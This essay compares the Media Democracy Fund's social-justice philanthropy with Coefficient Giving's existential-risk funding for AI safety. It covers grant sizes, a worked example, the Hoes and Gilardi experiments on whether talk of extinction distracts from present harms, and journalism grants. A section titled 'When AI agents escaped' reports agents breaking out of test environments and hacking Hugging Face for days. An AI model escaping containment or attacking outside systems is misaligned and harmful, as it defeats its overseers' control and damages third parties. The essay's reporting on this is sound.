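For AI work in the United States, Humanity AI largely fills the role that MDF filled for NetGain's members, who hired it as a manager. Humanity AI collects money from several large foundations, makes grants under a shared strategy and has its own executive director, Beth Goldberg, so its partners have no obvious need to hire MDF.

Humanity AI isn't simply NetGain under a new name, though, since only Ford and MacArthur, of the five NetGain members that InfluenceWatch named in 2023, are among its founding partners. It also didn't cause Ford to leave MDF, because Ford approved its closing grant eighteen months before Humanity AI began. The pool is modest so far, as the $18 million announced from it equals what NetGain committed to public interest technology in 2016. It is unclear how much of the other $482 million will pass through the pool.

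MDF also had a fund that could pay within days and a sister project that could support lobbying, and it made grants abroad. Humanity AI has announced no equivalent to any of these, though it is uncertain whether MDF can still offer all of them. Panoptykon would get nothing from Humanity AI's current open call, which funds only work in the United States. An American group that needed the same $25,000 would be asking for a third of the smallest grant on offer.

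## How does its approach differ from that of funders focused on existential risk?

MDF funds people whom technology is already harming, so that they can change the rules themselves. Funders focused on existential risk look for the grants most likely to prevent human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, even though such a catastrophe may never happen. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a leading funder of this work in AI. MDF is not known to have criticised such funders, so this contrast is inferred from how each side gives its money.

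### Letting the people harmed set priorities

Social justice philanthropy is grantmaking that aims to shift power to marginalised groups. Lentz describes it with a slogan from the field, "change, not charity". Ideally, the people a problem hurts most set the funding priorities and lead the grantmaking, or at least help lead it. Funders support them so that they can speak for themselves in policy disputes.

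Brunner tried to put this into practice in the Media Action Grassroots Network. Its coordinator, amalia deloney, designed procedures through which local groups decided together which issues mattered most and which campaigns to join. Part of the job was checking that each constituency felt its regional anchor represented it fairly.

Brunner had expected to spend a few years winning a better telecommunications law and then return to arts funding. After a decade, Brunner concluded that lasting policy change depends on relationships between groups, which form slowly. On this view, a grant can be worth making even if the campaign it funds loses, provided the groups end up stronger.

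MDF's approach works best when people can already see the harm, because it is hard to organise a community around a harm that nobody has suffered yet. In Hopkinson's *Interview with Amber French (Media Democracy Fund)* (2024), French called technology's harms "well-documented and well-understood" and said society needed accountability for them. French thought generative AI was speeding up problems MDF already worked on, such as the trade in personal data and the power of a few large companies. The interview does not mention extinction, but French did want institutions that would be ready for the next five or ten years, so MDF was not concerned only with the present.

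### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Coefficient Giving chooses causes before it chooses grants. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) set out three criteria for a cause. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, which matters because a dollar usually goes further where few others are being spent. Tractability is how much more progress extra money could buy.

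Lead poisoning did well on all three. It contributes to around 1 million deaths a year, yet philanthropists were spending $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1 percent of the funding for malaria or tuberculosis. Progress also seemed possible, because a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 percent after Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric. Coefficient then brought together 12 donors who committed more than $125 million.

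Coefficient argues that competition pushes companies to underinvest in AI safety, because they gain from more capable systems while other people bear much of the risk. The benefits of safety grants are harder to measure, because nobody can observe a small fall in the probability of a catastrophe. Coefficient accepts that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less useful for such grants, so its staff compare them by judgement and by progress towards intermediate goals.

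Its spending has grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Recent grants include:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend
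- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI

In 2024, the last year with figures for both, Coefficient committed about 37 times as much to AI safety as MDF paid out in grants and contracts across all its subjects. Other funders of public interest work on AI are small too. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that the fund gave €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals.

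Typical grants also differ in size. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, the usual first grant was $200,000 to $2 million a year, and Coefficient preferred to leave smaller grants to other funders. MDF's typical grant in 2018 was about $30,000.

Like MDF, Coefficient gives away other people's money, and in November 2025 it turned its programmes into pooled funds. It can also move fast, and approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient's staff also help to create organisations they think are missing. MDF did the same when it incubated a business association for the net neutrality campaign.

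They differ more in whom they answer to. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so one couple supplied roughly four-fifths of the money. MDF had to satisfy dozens of donors and, by its own principles, the communities it served. But MDF's staff decided whom to invite to apply, so those communities could influence its grants but not control them.

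### One decision, two rankings

A made-up example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose a funder has $300,000 and two proposals that each need all of it.

The first comes from groups of unemployed people in one US state, where faulty software wrongly stops the benefits of 10,000 people a year. Each person loses $3,000, for a total of $30 million a year. The groups have a 20 percent chance of getting the software fixed two years earlier than it otherwise would be. That would prevent $60 million in losses, so the expected gain is $12 million.

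The second comes from four researchers who want to build a test for AI agents that evade human control. Suppose the test would reduce by one in 10 million the chance of a catastrophe that kills 80 million people. That would save eight lives on average. If the funder values one life saved as much as $3 million in restored benefits, the expected gain is $24 million.

| | Benefits campaign | AI control test |
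|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $12 million | $24 million |
| Expected gain if the test is a quarter as effective | $12 million | $6 million |
| Who leads the work | People who lost benefits | Researchers |
| First choice on expected gain | Only if the test is less effective | On the original estimate |
| First choice for social justice philanthropy | Yes | No |

A funder that maximises expected benefit would choose the test. But if the test cut the risk by only one in 40 million, it would save two lives on average, and the funder would choose the benefits campaign instead. No experiment could tell those two probabilities apart, so the decision would depend on how far the funder trusted the researchers and their reasoning.

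A social justice funder would choose the campaign in either case, because the people harmed would lead it, they know what the software gets wrong, and their groups would be stronger even if the campaign failed. But if the unemployed people said that evictions were a more urgent problem, the funder should pay for work on evictions instead, a reason the calculation doesn't include.

Coefficient would probably never compare the two. Its AI governance call excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks", so the benefits campaign would have been ineligible. Coefficient also funds work that helps people today. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a commitment from Coefficient to GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective ways to save and improve lives. The benefits campaign would struggle there too, because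 the same money can usually do more for people in much poorer countries.

### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

The dispute became prominent in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

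The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender objected in *Scientific American* that year. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* for the common criticisms that speculation about future systems diverts attention from proven harms and that it suits technology companies. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, extended the first criticism to money in October 2023, warning that such speculation "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

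The argument about companies is roughly that if the main danger is an extremely powerful future system, the companies building it look uniquely important, and politicians turn to them for advice. New rules may then cover systems that don't exist yet but not today's products. This is a good reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, since a company can benefit from a warning even if it's true.

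In support of focusing on existential risk, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Jason Matheny's 2007 argument that human survival may be a good "requiring deliberate policies to protect". It adds that AI could threaten humanity without reaching human-level intelligence. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, sums up the main principle that the larger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. Extinction would also kill the people social justice funders want to help. This reasoning is weak in that nobody knows the probability, and a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any grant.

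Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction reduce public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 participants in the United States, the second with 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third with 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not affect the answers.

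Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group of the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

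One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the effect disappeared in the larger third study. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. University of Zurich news quoted Gilardi as saying that public debate "shouldn’t be ‘either-or.’"

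The study provides much less evidence about grants, because a foundation has to divide a budget, while someone filling in a survey can give every problem a high score. The participants also saw the headlines only once, whereas a foundation's board may hear the same warnings for years. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is false.

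The evidence on whether concern about extinction drew money away from work on present harms is indirect. Large foundations announced their $200 million AI initiative five months after the extinction statement, and the $500 million Humanity AI in 2025, so funding for present harms grew while talk of extinction was common. It might have grown faster without that talk, but Coefficient probably did not take its AI money from MDF's field. When Coefficient spends more on AI, its other causes, such as malaria, farm animals and housing, are more likely to lose funding.

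The figures also weaken the claim that catastrophic risk is the neglected side of AI philanthropy. Spread evenly over five years, Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. The comparison is rough, because some of Coefficient's commitments also cover several years. Safety work could still be badly underfunded relative to the danger, but that depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is disputed.

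Fear of extinction may not be the best way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages described nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

### When AI agents escaped

Since then, one of the feared dangers has begun to appear on a small scale. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In one incident, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving notes that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped with an independent investigation.

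With these incidents, loss of control is no longer only a forecast. It has identifiable victims and companies that can be held responsible, which makes it a suitable subject for the accountability work that MDF supports. The incidents do not show that extinction is likely, since hacking a company is far from overpowering humanity. Hoes and Gilardi's surveys were conducted too early to show how news of them changed public opinion.

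The two kinds of funder could support some of the same policies. Coefficient Giving's governance call included incident reporting, outside audits and legal liability, and gave a database of AI incidents as an example of a project it might fund. Such a database could record both an AI agent's escape and a wrongly stopped benefit payment. NetGain's help for whistleblowers could protect engineers who report concealed safety failures as well as those who report discrimination. The funders might still disagree about which harms a law should cover first. No group is known to have received grants from both MDF and Coefficient.

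### Safety money in journalism

Funding linked to AI safety has come closest to MDF's original field through grants for journalism. In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism announced that it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms and media projects by the end of 2027. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. Tarbell's funding supports that description. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants, records almost $26 million in donations since 2022, with 89 percent from Coefficient and 8 percent from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

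The first two grants were $250,000 to the Power and Influence team at NPR, the US public broadcaster, and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose in partnership with NPR. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the subjects Tarbell most wants to fund, including the conduct of leading AI companies, lobbying, incidents and the effects of AI on jobs. An MDF grantee could reasonably want all of these covered, but the list does not include racial discrimination or automated decisions about welfare.

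Tarbell leaves editorial decisions to the newsrooms, which protects individual stories, but it still influences coverage by choosing which subjects and teams to fund. Its influence also extends beyond the new grants, since Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review* among the newsrooms that have hosted its fellows. Tarbell is far from the only large donor. MacArthur Foundation's *More than $18 Million to Advance Global Journalism and Defend Press Freedom* (2026) announced a larger sum for journalism in general that December.

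Other journalism funders have different priorities. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories about extinction. It does not name Tarbell, whose recorded money comes mostly from philanthropists, though one of them, Moskovitz, made his fortune from Facebook. The center is paying nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate how AI affects their own communities. Their combined funding will be less than Tarbell gave NPR's team.

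In *Corporate news curated our dystopian reality. Funders must support an alternative*, written for the Racial Equity in Journalism Fund, Bell and Carter (2026) ask donors to support independent outlets rooted in communities. Such outlets are closer to Brunner's idea of trusted local messengers than a national show about AI is.
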